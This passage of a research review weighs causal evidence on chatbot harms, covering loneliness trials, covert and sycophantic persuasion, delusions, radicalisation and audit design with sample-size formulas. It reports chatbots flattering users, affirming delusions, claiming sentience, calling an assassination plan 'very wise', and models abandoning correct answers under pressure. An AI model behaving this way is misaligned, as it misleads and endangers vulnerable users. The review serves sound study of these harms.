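Panels, which question the same people repeatedly, can at least show what came first. In a panel published in *Psychological Science* in 2026, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn used 12 months of data on more than 2,000 people in English-speaking countries, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that people who felt emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and that people who used them more felt more isolated four months later. This is better evidence than a one-time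 survey, but someone whose marriage is slowly failing might start chatting in March and be lonelier in July for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Folk and Dunn tracked major life events, but this can account only for the events they asked about.

Panel studies also lose participants over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with a chatbot to lower well-being through less contact with humans. The study surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them responded again about a year later. It corrected statistically for the other 743, but any such correction depends on assumptions about why people didn't reply.

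### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The basic test is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot or not, so that both groups start with roughly equal numbers of lonely people and people with failing marriages. Random assignment also tends to balance traits that nobody thought to measure. If one group ends up lonelier by more than chance would explain, the assignment caused the difference. A trial of aggregate harm also has to run for weeks, because a single session can't show the effects of repeated use.

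*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen), which made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

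The first version of the paper reported small differences between conditions. For example, people who used a voice chatbot ended slightly less lonely than people who typed. But this comparison held daily usage constant, and the voices led people to talk for longer (5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day for the two voices, against 4.4 for text). Comparing only people who talked equally long therefore undoes part of the random assignment. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

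They did find that people who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. But participants chose how much to use it, so this is a correlation within a trial, with the same weakness as the French survey. The analysis adjusts for how lonely people were at the start, but it can't adjust for later events, such as a breakup in the second week that left a participant lonelier and also led them to talk to the chatbot more. Fang gave a similar warning in MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, saying the researchers were wary of people concluding that more use necessarily does harm.

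The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it provides almost no evidence about whether ChatGPT causes loneliness. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, which Fang and colleagues say could be due to holidays or the season. The trial compared ways of using a chatbot and found none that was detectably worse than the others. It is also a weak test of dependence, because participants first answered questions about dependence after a week of use, when any early rise would already have happened.

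### The French trial

A much larger trial does have a control group that carried on as usual. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with any generative AI tool they liked. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports 12,365 participants, half of them in the control group. The people asked to talk to AI enjoyed the conversations, but they ended the month lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives than the control group, and they ate more dinners alone.

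The count of dinners is the most persuasive evidence. Someone who has spent a month examining their feelings might describe them more gloomily without being any worse off, but mood has less influence on a count of meals. However, the abstract gives only the direction of these effects, not their size, and a trial this large can detect differences too small for anyone to notice.

Before the trial began, the three economists set out in their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) what they would measure and which competing explanations they would consider. Daily conversations with an AI might help people put their worries into words, or might encourage them to brood. The conversations might also give people the confidence to see friends, or might take the friends' place. The results fit the explanations that people brooded more and that the AI replaced friends. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation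 may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination.

If brooding did the damage, however, writing about personal problems in a notebook every evening might have done the same. The trial had no notebook group, so it shows the effect of daily personal conversations with an AI but not how much of that effect is due to the AI. The economists found that people ended up worse off, which an aggregate harm requires, but they never saw the conversations, so nobody can say whether each reply would have passed review.

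### Taking the chatbot away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked 36 services with a browser extension. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their general well-being and working hours did not change measurably. Two weeks after the ban ended, the two-week group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group.

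This may be the closest anyone has come to measuring an aggregate harm, because a reviewer would probably object to few of the individual replies. Of the participants, 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. But in 7.7% of their comments on the experience, people in the two-week group described turning to friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from an AI. If each good answer removes a small reason to contact someone, many of them together could leave a person lonelier.

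The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 and found one a third that size. When a small trial finds a small effect, it tends to overestimate it, because only the larger estimates reach statistical significance. In addition, 86% of the two-week group finished but only 74% of the one-day group did, probably because the first group could earn $80 for abstaining and the second $5.71. If the more contented members of the one-day group dropped out, those who stayed would look lonelier than the full group was. An analysis that adjusted for dropout gave similar results. Participants also knew that they had given up AI and may have expected to feel better for it.

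Loneliness fell more among people with older accounts, but how many minutes a day they usually spent with AI made no difference. This makes it harder to read the MIT result as proof that heavy daily use causes the harm.

### Changing only the flattery

Some trials compare versions of a chatbot, which is more useful to a provider deciding what to build. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of one model, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas over three weeks. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They spent as much time with other people as before, but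 enjoyed it less. They also became almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family.

The instructions on tone and format were the same in every version, so the difference between the groups is good evidence that the flattery itself caused it. The neutral version is also the kind of safer alternative that Kagan's argument about pollution requires. Its drawback is that users like the flattery. When the researchers let 500 other people try all three versions, 55% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Flattery probably has a smaller effect in everyday use than in the experiment, because the researchers chose topics in which the user had done, or was considering, something unwise.

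The timing of the effects helps show how the harm builds up. The shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and then persisted. Of the reactions participants recorded after each session, only the feeling of being understood kept growing, even though the chatbot remembered nothing between sessions. An early shift that holds steady looks more like the invented example in which people forget 5% at each exchange than the one in which they forget nothing. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, the gap in social contact widened over the fortnight. Neither trial lasted long enough to show what happens over a year.

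*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to versions of a model that sought a relationship with the user more or less strongly. The researchers created these versions by adjusting the model's internal activity, and tracked people's reactions over 20 daily sessions. Random assignment let them plot how reactions changed with strength without lonelier people's choice of stronger versions skewing the results. Nobody has yet randomised minutes of use in the same way, which would be needed to settle the MIT finding.

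### Trials that found benefits, or nothing

Several studies are more favourable to chatbots. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that a companion app relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. According to De Freitas's account in To Vima, about 1,100 people used such an app daily for a week. The journal version (2026) describes the reductions as momentary. This is compatible with the French result, because a person can feel less lonely after every conversation and still be lonelier at the end of the month than at the start.

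beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks either chatting daily with a supportive bot called Sam, texting a randomly chosen fellow student, or writing a short journal entry. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that Sam improved students' mood more than journaling did, but only those who texted another student were less lonely after two weeks. Unlike the French trial, this one had a journal group for comparison, and the chatbot did no evident harm relative to journaling.

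Osmonbekov also mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Osmonbekov mentions no comparison group. People who join a programme when they are at their loneliest tend to improve somewhat whatever the programme does, so the drop alone doesn't show that the chatbot helped, though it may have. Older people who live alone also have fewer conversations for a chatbot to replace than office workers do, so a trial in one group is weak evidence about the other.

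In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either a companion chatbot or word games and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. This result is less reassuring if a trial this small could detect only large effects.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a trial has two equal groups of *n* people, and the true difference between them is *d* standard deviations. Chance alone makes the measured difference vary from trial to trial, with a typical error of √(2/*n*). Researchers usually call a result significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 times that error. To reach this mark in 80% of trials (80% power), the true difference has to be a further 0.84 errors away from zero, or 2.8 in all. So *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*), which rearranges to:

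*n* = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 therefore takes about 390 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,270. Because *d* is squared, an effect a quarter as large takes sixteen times as many people to detect.

These changes are small in everyday terms. The MIT trial measured loneliness as the average of eight answers, each on a scale from 1 to 4, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.77. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is slightly more than the change if each person moved one answer by one step. An effect of 0.05 standard deviations is about the change if three in ten people moved one answer by one step and the rest changed nothing.

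The table applies the formula to the trials, assuming equal groups where the exact split isn't known and ignoring dropout.

| Trial and comparison | People per group | Smallest effect it would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues: daily AI conversations or life as usual | about 6,180 | 0.05 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues: sycophantic or neutral chatbot | about 340 | 0.21 |
| Fang and colleagues: one voice or text condition against another | about 327 | 0.22 |
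| Zhao and colleagues: 14 days or one day without AI | 306 and 319 | 0.22 |
| UBC Psychology: chatbot or journal | about 99 | 0.40 |
| Guingrich and Graziano: chatbot or word games | about 92 | 0.41 |

These figures are somewhat pessimistic, because researchers who measure loneliness at the start can adjust for much of the variation between people. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.8, the required sample falls by 64% and the detectable effect by 40%. The MIT trial could then detect an effect of about 0.13 and the French trial about 0.03. Dropout makes small effects harder to detect. The French economists planned for 4,000 people per group at the end, which gives a detectable effect of 0.06 without any adjustment.

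On this scale, the two main trials don't contradict each other. Even if the MIT researchers had included a group of 327 people who used no chatbot, a true effect of 0.1 would have reached significance only about a quarter of the time, and an effect of 0.05 about one time in ten, without the adjustment for starting scores. A provider that cites the MIT trial as evidence of safety is relying on a trial that would probably have missed a harm this small. The small trials of companions and word games could rule out only effects far larger than any the big trials have found.

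Trials also measure smaller effects when participants don't follow their assignments. The French economists planned to compare everyone assigned to the conversations with everyone in the control group, including people who skipped the conversations and control participants who already confided in a chatbot. This keeps the groups comparable. But if the assignment changed the behaviour of only half the people, an effect of 0.1 on that half would appear as 0.05 overall.

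### Harm that the average hides

The calculations so far assume that a chatbot affects everyone about equally. Suppose instead that it harms 2% of users by 0.5 standard deviations and does nothing to the rest. That harm is substantial, ten times the smallest effect that the French trial could reliably detect, but it moves the average by only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting that takes 15.7 ÷ 0.01², or about 157,000 people per group, 25 times as many as the French trial had. At its actual size, the trial would include about 124 harmed users in the chatbot group and would probably show no significant effect.

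If the same chatbot also helped one user in ten by 0.1 standard deviations, the average would not change, and comparing averages would not reveal the harm however large the sample. OpenAI acknowledges that averages in its own platform-wide data may not show the effects of emotional use of ChatGPT, because such use is concentrated in a small group of users. Only the largest providers could run a trial with 157,000 people per group, for instance by withholding a feature from a random group of users (a holdback experiment).

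A trial would need far fewer people if researchers found the vulnerable ones first. If they could identify the 2% in advance, they would need only 63 of them per group to detect an effect of 0.5. Even a crude screening test would help. If one in five of the people it selected were vulnerable, the average effect would be 0.1 and the trial would need about 1,570 people per group, a hundredth of the original number.

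Nobody has such a test yet. Fang and colleagues found more emotional dependence among people who trusted the chatbot more and among those who had used companion apps before, but these are correlations from an exploratory search. Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery did not have stronger effects on people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. They had named those groups beforehand, as the French economists did when they listed initial loneliness, remote work, age, gender and relationship status. Naming groups beforehand matters because anyone who tests twenty unrelated subgroups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one effect that isn't there.

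The people at greatest risk may also never enter a trial. Allan Brooks spent 300 hours with ChatGPT in three weeks, or about 14 hours a day. The heaviest user in the MIT trial averaged 28 minutes a day over a month. No ethics board would let researchers assign anyone to Brooks's schedule. Taking a chatbot away from someone who already uses one that much is easier to justify, but Zhao and colleagues admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, and a dependent user would probably refuse that offer.

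## Testing whether repeated exchanges shift beliefs or radicalise

Beliefs are in one way easier to test than dependence, because a researcher can pick a belief in advance, have a chatbot try to change it, and measure whether it changes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) did this over two months in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which makes theirs the most direct test so far of whether many small attempts at persuasion add up.

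The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view on a certain economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. If the groups were equal, each had about 1,050 people, and the smallest effect the trial had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.12 standard deviations. The true covert effect could therefore be zero, or two or three times the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be close to that of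 the open conversation.

The covert effect may be small because the policy seldom came up. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets gives it few openings to argue about economics. The trial is good evidence of how far a chatbot with a hidden agenda would sway ordinary users on one political question, but much weaker evidence about someone who returns to the same subject every night, as Allan Brooks did with his formula. Brooks's belief was also personal, and he arrived at it in conversation with a chatbot that agreed with him instead of opposing him. As in the loneliness trials, the average could also hide large effects on a few people, such as a shift of one standard deviation in 3% of participants.

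Eight weeks is also short compared with the years people may spend with an assistant, and whether the effect would keep growing depends on how it fades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the covert chatbot gave one small push a week, and each push faded steadily, with 40% left after a month, the total would level off at about 0.04 standard deviations, barely above what Velez and colleagues measured. If instead 60% of each push faded within days and the rest was permanent, the same eight-week result would grow to about 0.19 after a year. Both patterns would look the same in a single follow-up after a month.

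Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an open attempt to persuade them. Other work supports this conclusion. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model had a large effect on people's answers when researchers explicitly told it to argue for a side, but no detectable effect without that instruction. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) points out that AI now beats champion debaters at changing minds in studies, yet there is no evidence of such persuasion outside them. However, a one-point shift would be hard to detect outside a study, and it could still matter if a chatbot pushed millions of voters in the same direction. The trial's chatbot instead argued against each person's view, so its effects on the two sides would largely have cancelled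 out.

### When the chatbot agrees

Most chatbots are more likely to agree with their users than to secretly argue with them. Several experiments have tested the effects of this agreement, and their results seem to conflict because they compared the agreeable chatbot with different things.

| Experiment | Chatbot tested | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Told to validate the user's politics | A chat about cats and dogs | Views 2.7 points more extreme, certainty up 4 points |
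| Rathje and colleagues | Ordinary GPT-4o | A chat about cats and dogs | No significant change in extremity |
| Cheng and colleagues | Sycophantic, discussing a real quarrel | A non-sycophantic chatbot | Users felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to make amends |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, for three weeks | A neutral chatbot | No significant difference in certainty or intellectual humility |
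| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary, mildly sycophantic | No chatbot | People with opposite leanings ended 0.22 standard deviations closer together |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Strongly sycophantic | No chatbot | No significant difference |

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the political experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o, most of them about gun control and the control group about pets (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). A chatbot that challenged people made their views 2.3 points less extreme (Iyer, 2025, *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*). Participants considered the challenging chatbot highly biased and the flattering one unbiased, so they were least wary of the one that hardened their views.

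The experiments on quarrels found larger effects. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. They also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right, and half a point lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise make amends. The differences were bigger in two further experiments, where people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. Feelings of being in the right were 62% and 43% higher with the sycophantic reply, and willingness to make amends was 28% and 21% lower. But in both, the alternative reply reflected the view of online commenters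 who had judged the person to be in the wrong, so some of the gap may come from good advice changing people's minds rather than from flattery.

Unlike the experiments on quarrels, Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) included a comparison group without a chatbot. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before choosing. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still moved people away from their initial leanings. Of the 249 researchers they asked to predict the result, 82% expected the opposite. The likely explanation is that even a biased adviser mentions things the user hadn't thought of. In tasks with a right answer, people who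 talked to the chatbot were somewhat more accurate.

When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more flattering, its moderating effect shrank. A flattering chatbot can therefore leave people better informed than no chatbot would, but worse informed than a less flattering one would. Whether it harmed them may depend on which of these alternatives we compare it with. Kagan's argument about the polluting factory supports comparing it with the less flattering chatbot.

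The experiments also suggest that a chatbot's agreement affects views through the facts it supplies. Rathje and colleagues separated validation from facts in their third experiment, with 1,183 people. A chatbot that agreed and supplied supporting facts made views more extreme than one that disagreed and supplied opposing facts. Without facts, it made no difference whether the chatbot agreed. This matches the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, in which a chatbot misled an ideally rational user by choosing which true evidence to report. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 people try to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. An unmodified chatbot made them more confident without bringing them closer to the rule, much as a deliberately sycophantic one did.

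Requiring accuracy helps, though it may not be enough. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model allowed to lie could raise belief in the theory about as well as it could lower it. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much less able to mislead people. Later corrections also reversed the increase in belief, which fits how quickly Brooks gave up his theory after consulting Gemini.

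### Whether agreement builds up

Nearly all of these experiments measured people after a single sitting, so they show that a chatbot can shift a belief but not that the shifts accumulate across conversations. If an eight-turn chat makes someone less willing to apologise, the harm comes from one conversation, and a reviewer who read all of it could catch it.

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is the main test of repeated agreement, and its results on beliefs are reassuring. After twelve conversations, people who used a flattering chatbot were no less humble about their opinions than people who used a neutral one, and no more inclined to rate themselves above average. Their certainty after each conversation stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. The flattering chatbot did, however, reduce people's satisfaction with their social lives. In a separate experiment with 1,099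 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a similar asymmetry. Conversations in which an AI argued against people's political views lowered their confidence in those views for up to 21 days, but conversations in which it argued for the views did not raise it. This conflicts with the result of Rathje and colleagues, and the choice of topics doesn't obviously explain why, since both studies included immigration. At the least, the conflict is a reason not to assume that every agreeable reply strengthens a belief by a fixed amount, as in the invented log-odds example.

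The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues also differed from the worrying cases because its participants chose from 16 kinds of dilemma and didn't have to return to the same belief, and its chatbot kept no memory between sessions. Brooks talked about one theory for 300 hours. A trial closer to his case would have a chatbot with memory agree for weeks about one belief the user cares about, perhaps a harmless one such as a theory about a favourite novel. Without such a trial, the evidence for belief drift consists of convincing results from single conversations, two discouraging results from longer ones, and the histories of people who came to harm.

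### Delusions

Those histories mostly concern delusions, which researchers can't ethically try to create. So they rely on case reports, reviews of patient records and estimates of how common the problem is, none of which can show that a chatbot caused the delusions.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) is a case report on a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Drugs had brought on the mania, but a chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The report quotes some of the exchanges, so it doesn't depend only on his memory of them. It is good evidence that a chatbot can affirm a user's delusions, but it can't show whether the man would have been less ill or sought help sooner without the chatbot.

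The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions. He and his colleagues later searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. Clinicians rarely ask about chatbots and patients may not mention them, so the true number could be higher. But a note that a patient talked to ChatGPT about his delusions doesn't establish that ChatGPT made them worse.

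Moore and colleagues collected logs that cover far fewer people in much more detail. The 19 users and their chatbots exchanged 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per user. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. A reviewer checking messages one at a time could reject many of those claims to sentience.

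The best-known estimate of prevalence comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. But by the World Health Organization's estimate, about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so a product this popular would have many users with psychosis even if it had never harmed anyone. To find out how many cases chatbots cause, researchers would have to compare how often psychosis begins or worsens in similar people who do and don't use them.

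*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have built the technology of the day into their delusions for more than a century. Unlike a radio or a satellite, a chatbot answers the user. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose a provisional mechanism in which a user's existing vulnerability combines with the chatbot's flattery and its tendency to make things up. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, describes "AI-associated psychosis" as a label rather than an established diagnosis, and concludes that the evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Chatbots seem more likely to prolong or worsen delusions in people who are already ill than to create them in people who were well. Brooks might be an example of someone who was well, but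 the clinicians who examined his case disagreed about that.

### Radicalisation by chatbot

The evidence that chatbots radicalise people is thin. It consists of a few criminal cases, tests with simulated users, and experiments like the one on conspiracy theories, in which researchers told the model to mislead.

The best-documented criminal case is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, when he was 19, and told police he was there to kill the Queen. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them sexual, with Sarai, a companion chatbot he had created on Replika. When he told Sarai that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied, "That's very wise." In October 2023 a judge at the Old Bailey in London sentenced him to nine years in custody, to begin in a psychiatric hospital,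 and a further five on licence.

Chail wanted revenge for the 1919 massacre of Indians by British troops at Amritsar, and he had tried to join the armed forces to get close to the royal family before he began talking to the chatbot Sarai. The judge found that he had been acting on homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic. Sarai therefore probably didn't give him the idea, though it may have strengthened his resolve. The court was deciding his sentence and didn't have to determine whether he would have gone to Windsor without Sarai. The case is also a poor example of aggregate harm, because any competent reviewer would have rejected "That's very wise" as an answer to an assassination plan.

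### What recommender systems add

Researchers have studied radicalisation for longer in recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts a user sees next. There too, each suggested video may be acceptable, but a long series, each slightly more extreme than the last, might lead a viewer to beliefs they would never have reached on their own. Extremists may watch a lot of YouTube because they went looking for extreme videos, so their heavy viewing doesn't show that the recommendations radicalised them.

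Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues separated the two explanations in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). They built automated accounts that first watched the same videos as a real person, so that YouTube would treat them alike. Some accounts then kept copying the person's choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. The difference between the two groups shows the effect of the person's own choices. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had chosen, and the gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of partisan material. When an account switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos.

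Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) found similar results when they tracked what 1,181 Americans watched. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial or gender resentment, and YouTube rarely recommended those channels to people who didn't subscribe to similar ones. However, both studies took place after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce the spread of borderline videos, so they don't rule out harm from the earlier version.

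More recent experiments measure opinions as well as viewing. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) showed nearly 9,000 people real YouTube videos on a copy of the site and slanted the recommendations towards one side or towards increasingly extreme content. Short exposure had limited effects on political attitudes. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, found a clearer effect over seven weeks. Turning on the algorithmic feed moved X users towards more conservative positions on some questions, but people who already had it did not move back when it was turned off. This was apparently because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts they continued to see. A test that only turned the feed off for existing users would therefore have missed its effect.

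None of these experiments measured support for violence. Their main lesson for chatbots is that users' own choices can explain much of what looks like an algorithm's effect. The YouTube test would be difficult to repeat on a chatbot. An automated account can replay the videos someone watched, but a person's next message depends on the chatbot's last reply, so replaying their old messages wouldn't show how they would have answered different replies.

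### Ranking the evidence

Of the three harms, dependence has the strongest causal evidence, but only for its social effects. In some randomised trials lasting weeks, daily personal conversations with AI increased loneliness and giving up AI reduced it, though the effects were small and other trials showed no effect. The evidence is much weaker that use becomes hard to reduce, which is also part of the definition of dependence.

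Experiments leave little doubt that a single conversation can change a belief, and selective presentation of facts is a plausible explanation. The longer trials found that this effect grew little or not at all over repeated exchanges, but they did not test the conditions in which the worst cases arose. The evidence on delusions is still mostly case histories.

The evidence for radicalisation is by far the weakest. No randomised trial has shown that repeated chatbot use makes people more willing to support or commit violence, and in the best-documented case the man already had a plan before he started using the chatbot.

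## Building an audit that can detect harm across many replies

Most randomised trials of chatbots come from outside researchers, who test a product after millions of people have started using it. An audit is narrower. It checks whether one system, as a company actually runs it, does a particular harm, and its result should reach someone who can change the system. To audit for aggregate harm, someone has to make six decisions, in this order:

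1. Name the adverse outcome.
2. Choose the unit to count: a conversation, a user-month (everything one person does with the system in a month) or a whole population.
3. Fix the baseline for comparison.
4. Choose a method.
5. Set the result that will trigger action, before collecting any data.
6. Decide who will see the result.

Suppose a provider plans to give its assistant memory across chats and worries that this will make people dependent on it. "Dependence" is too vague to measure directly, so the auditor might count the evenings users spend with friends or family each week. Time spent chatting would be a poor measure, because people may also chat longer when an assistant becomes more useful.

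The choice of unit can change the result severalfold. OpenAI (2025), in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, but only 0.03% of messages did. Evenings with friends can be counted per person but not per message, so the auditor of the memory feature should count user-months. The obvious baseline is the same assistant without memory. A comparison with no assistant would measure the effect of the whole assistant, and comparing users with themselves a few months earlier would confuse the effect of memory with that of the season.

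A rule such as "act if the audit finds a significant harm" rewards a provider for running small audits, which rarely find anything significant. A better rule would be to release the feature only if the audit rules out a loss of more than, say, one evening a month. Setting the rule before the results are known also makes it harder to explain away bad ones. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI, some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the update. None of the tests that could have blocked the release measured sycophancy.

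The audit result should go to whoever can stop the release and to someone whose pay doesn't depend on it. EU law already requires outside audits of some very large services.

### How a small lean becomes visible

Suppose an auditor scores every reply for how far it agrees with the user, and the system's average is 0.1 standard deviations above the baseline. One reply shows nothing, because replies ordinarily vary by ten times that much. But the average of *n* independent replies varies far less than a single reply does. The z-score, which is the gap from the baseline divided by its typical chance error, is:

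*z* = 0.1 × √*n*

One reply gives a *z* of 0.1, and 900 replies together give a *z* of 3. Chance alone would produce a score at least that far from zero in about one audit in 370. Nine replies from each of 100 users give the same score, provided that the replies all lean the same way and vary independently.

Replies to one user usually aren't independent, since a conversation that starts with flattery tends to continue that way. If any two replies to the same user have a correlation of 0.1, then 900 replies to one user carry about as much information about the system as 10 independent ones, and *z* falls to 0.3. Nine replies to each of 100 users carry as much information as 500 independent ones, which gives a *z* of 2.2. Returning to a *z* of 3 would take 180 users with nine replies each. An auditor who wants to know how a system behaves in general should therefore sample many users instead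 of reading one long transcript.

An audit can also miss a pattern if it scores the wrong trait. A chatbot that agrees with everyone pushes left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right, so its average political lean could be zero while its average agreement is high. The formula also assumes that the auditor knows the baseline exactly. If the auditor had to estimate it from the previous version of the system, reaching the same *z* would take 1,800 replies from each version. Even a very high *z* shows that the system leans without showing that anyone is worse off.

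### Long conversations with simulated users

In the cheapest method, one language model plays the user, the system under test replies, and a third model scores the replies. Auditors can run hundreds of these conversations before release without putting anyone at risk.

The strongest case for long test conversations comes from work on sycophancy. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user insist on a mistake for up to 25 turns, with a new argument each time. The mistake was either a stereotype or a false claim, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. A model "collapsed" when it asserted the mistake as a general truth in its own voice.

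| Model | False claims: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false claims include the 2–8% of cases in which the model didn't give the right answer even at the start, and Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge. A five-turn audit would have suggested that GPT-5.6 Terra never endorses a stereotype. But the simulated user never gives in, changes the subject or ends the conversation, so the rates show what persistent pressure can do, not how often it happens. Output-level review could also catch a collapse, because the reply is visibly bad. The judge's score of 0 to 4 for how firmly each reply held the correct position is more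 useful for measuring aggregate harm, because it records the small concessions made along the way.

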